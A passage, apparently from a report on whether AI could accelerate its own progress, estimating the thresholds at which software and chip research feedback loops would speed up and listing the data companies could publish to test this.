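Spending data could replace the survey if a more capable model can be treated as equivalent to extra copies of the old one. An older study of the trade-off between training a model and running it implies that one index point is equivalent to 15 to 30 percent more copies. If companies divide their budgets efficiently, the effect of more copies on research effort equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI. Multiplying that share by the percentage of extra copies per point gives the effect of one index point on research effort. At 30 percent per point, companies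 would have to spend about half of their research budgets on running AI to reach the threshold. At 15 percent, even the entire budget would barely be enough.

No company publishes the share of its research compute that it uses to run coding models. OpenAI said in July 2026 that its share had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must therefore have started at 1 percent or less, but it could now be anywhere from very small to very large.

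The r value of 1 looks more reliable, but the threshold depends heavily on it. The table shows the results if research effort tripled each year while algorithmic efficiency grew at other published rates.

| Growth of algorithmic efficiency per year | r | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, large models) | 0.8 | 18 percent |
| 3-fold (pretraining, the value they use) | 1.0 | 15 percent |
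| 3.5-fold (all stages of training) | 1.1 | 13 percent |
| 10-fold (all stages, a 2026 estimate) | 2.1 | 7 percent |

In the bottom row, the estimated 9 percent is above the threshold. However, research effort has probably also grown faster than threefold lately, which would push r back down. This way of estimating r also assumes steady growth, so it becomes unreliable when progress accelerates, which is what it is meant to detect.

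Cunningham and colleagues consider the slope of 6.5 the best measured of the three. It agrees reasonably well with the recent trend. If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, that slope predicts a rise of 16 to 18 points a year. In Epoch AI's published scores, the best models gained 8.55 points between August 2025 and March 2026, or about 15 a year.

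Still, the 6.5 depends on estimates of training compute that have been uncertain since 2024, and that Kaplan says are too high for Claude. Newer models also tend to have more compute and better methods, so the slope may include gains that came from methods. In that case the true number is lower and the threshold is above 15 percent. If new methods work best in large models, more compute and better methods don't raise the index equally, so the slope measures only the effect of compute.

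Software could also pass the threshold for a while and then drop below it. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no compute, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary episodes growth spurts, and expect them wherever results are easy to check. The start of a growth spurt would look the same in the data as the start of a lasting acceleration.

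### The matching test for chips

For chips, the question is whether hardware price-performance grows faster and faster while the research effort from outside the loop does not. Its growth has averaged about 49 percent a year since 2016. The law of motion gives the amount of research needed to keep up that pace, and shows how growth would slow if effort stayed flat (with λ at 1):

| r | Yearly growth in effort needed to hold 49 percent | Growth of price-performance after three years of flat effort |
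|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 percent | 38 percent |
| 4 | 10 percent | 36 percent |
| 2 | 22 percent | 28 percent |

The middle column also gives the threshold for the chip technology loop. At an r of 4, chips keep improving at 49 percent a year if each year's improvement adds 10 percent to chip research effort, without any increase in staff, equipment or spending on AI. If it adds more, progress accelerates.

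The industry won't hold its budgets fixed for a test, so anyone running one would have to subtract the effect of growing budgets, including AI budgets. If a chip company doubles its number of AI agents by doubling its AI budget, the increase comes from outside the loop. It comes from inside the loop only if better chips let the same budget run more agents. Gains from better AI models belong to the software loop, so they count only in a test of both loops together.

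Three things could make price-performance seem to accelerate when chip technology did not:

- **Profit margins.** If a chip costs $10,000 to make and its price falls from $40,000 to $20,000, performance per dollar doubles without any research. At the recent pace, that equals about 21 months of progress.
- **Number formats.** Moving from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic can double a chip's peak speed, but only once. The cost of running a fixed model at a fixed quality is a better measure than peak speed.
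- **Spending surges.** More money for chip research can speed up progress temporarily, and more money for production can make the supply of compute grow much faster than the chips improve.

Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips show how computing power can grow mostly through greater supply rather than better technology. The total computing power of the chips shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But the number of chips rose by about 65 percent, so the average chip was only about 21 percent more powerful. Part of that gain came from a shift in sales toward better models that customers could already buy.

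Cunningham and colleagues list the figures they would like AI companies to publish. Most of them have a close counterpart for chips:

| What is unknown | Figures from AI companies | Figures from chip companies |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of progress | Training compute of each model since 2024, and algorithmic efficiency at several scales | Manufacturing cost of each chip, and its speed and power use on a fixed task |
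| Research effort | Yearly spending on researchers, experiments and running AI for research, adjusted for prices | Yearly spending on engineers, AI, test wafers and laboratory equipment, adjusted for prices |
| AI's contribution | Trials that give similar teams older or newer models | Engineering hours and design time for similar chips, with and without AI agents |

A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would show whether extra AI labour can make up for a shortage of experiments. One could ask managers in chip research the same question, with test wafers in place of compute.

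The results would take years to appear. The chip technology loop takes about three and a half years to complete, so today's chip prices mostly reflect research from before AI agents were useful. New chip generations appear about every two years, and it takes at least three of them to tell whether the growth rate has changed. Engineering hours and design times would show AI's effect years earlier, but only on design, not on the manufacturing process.
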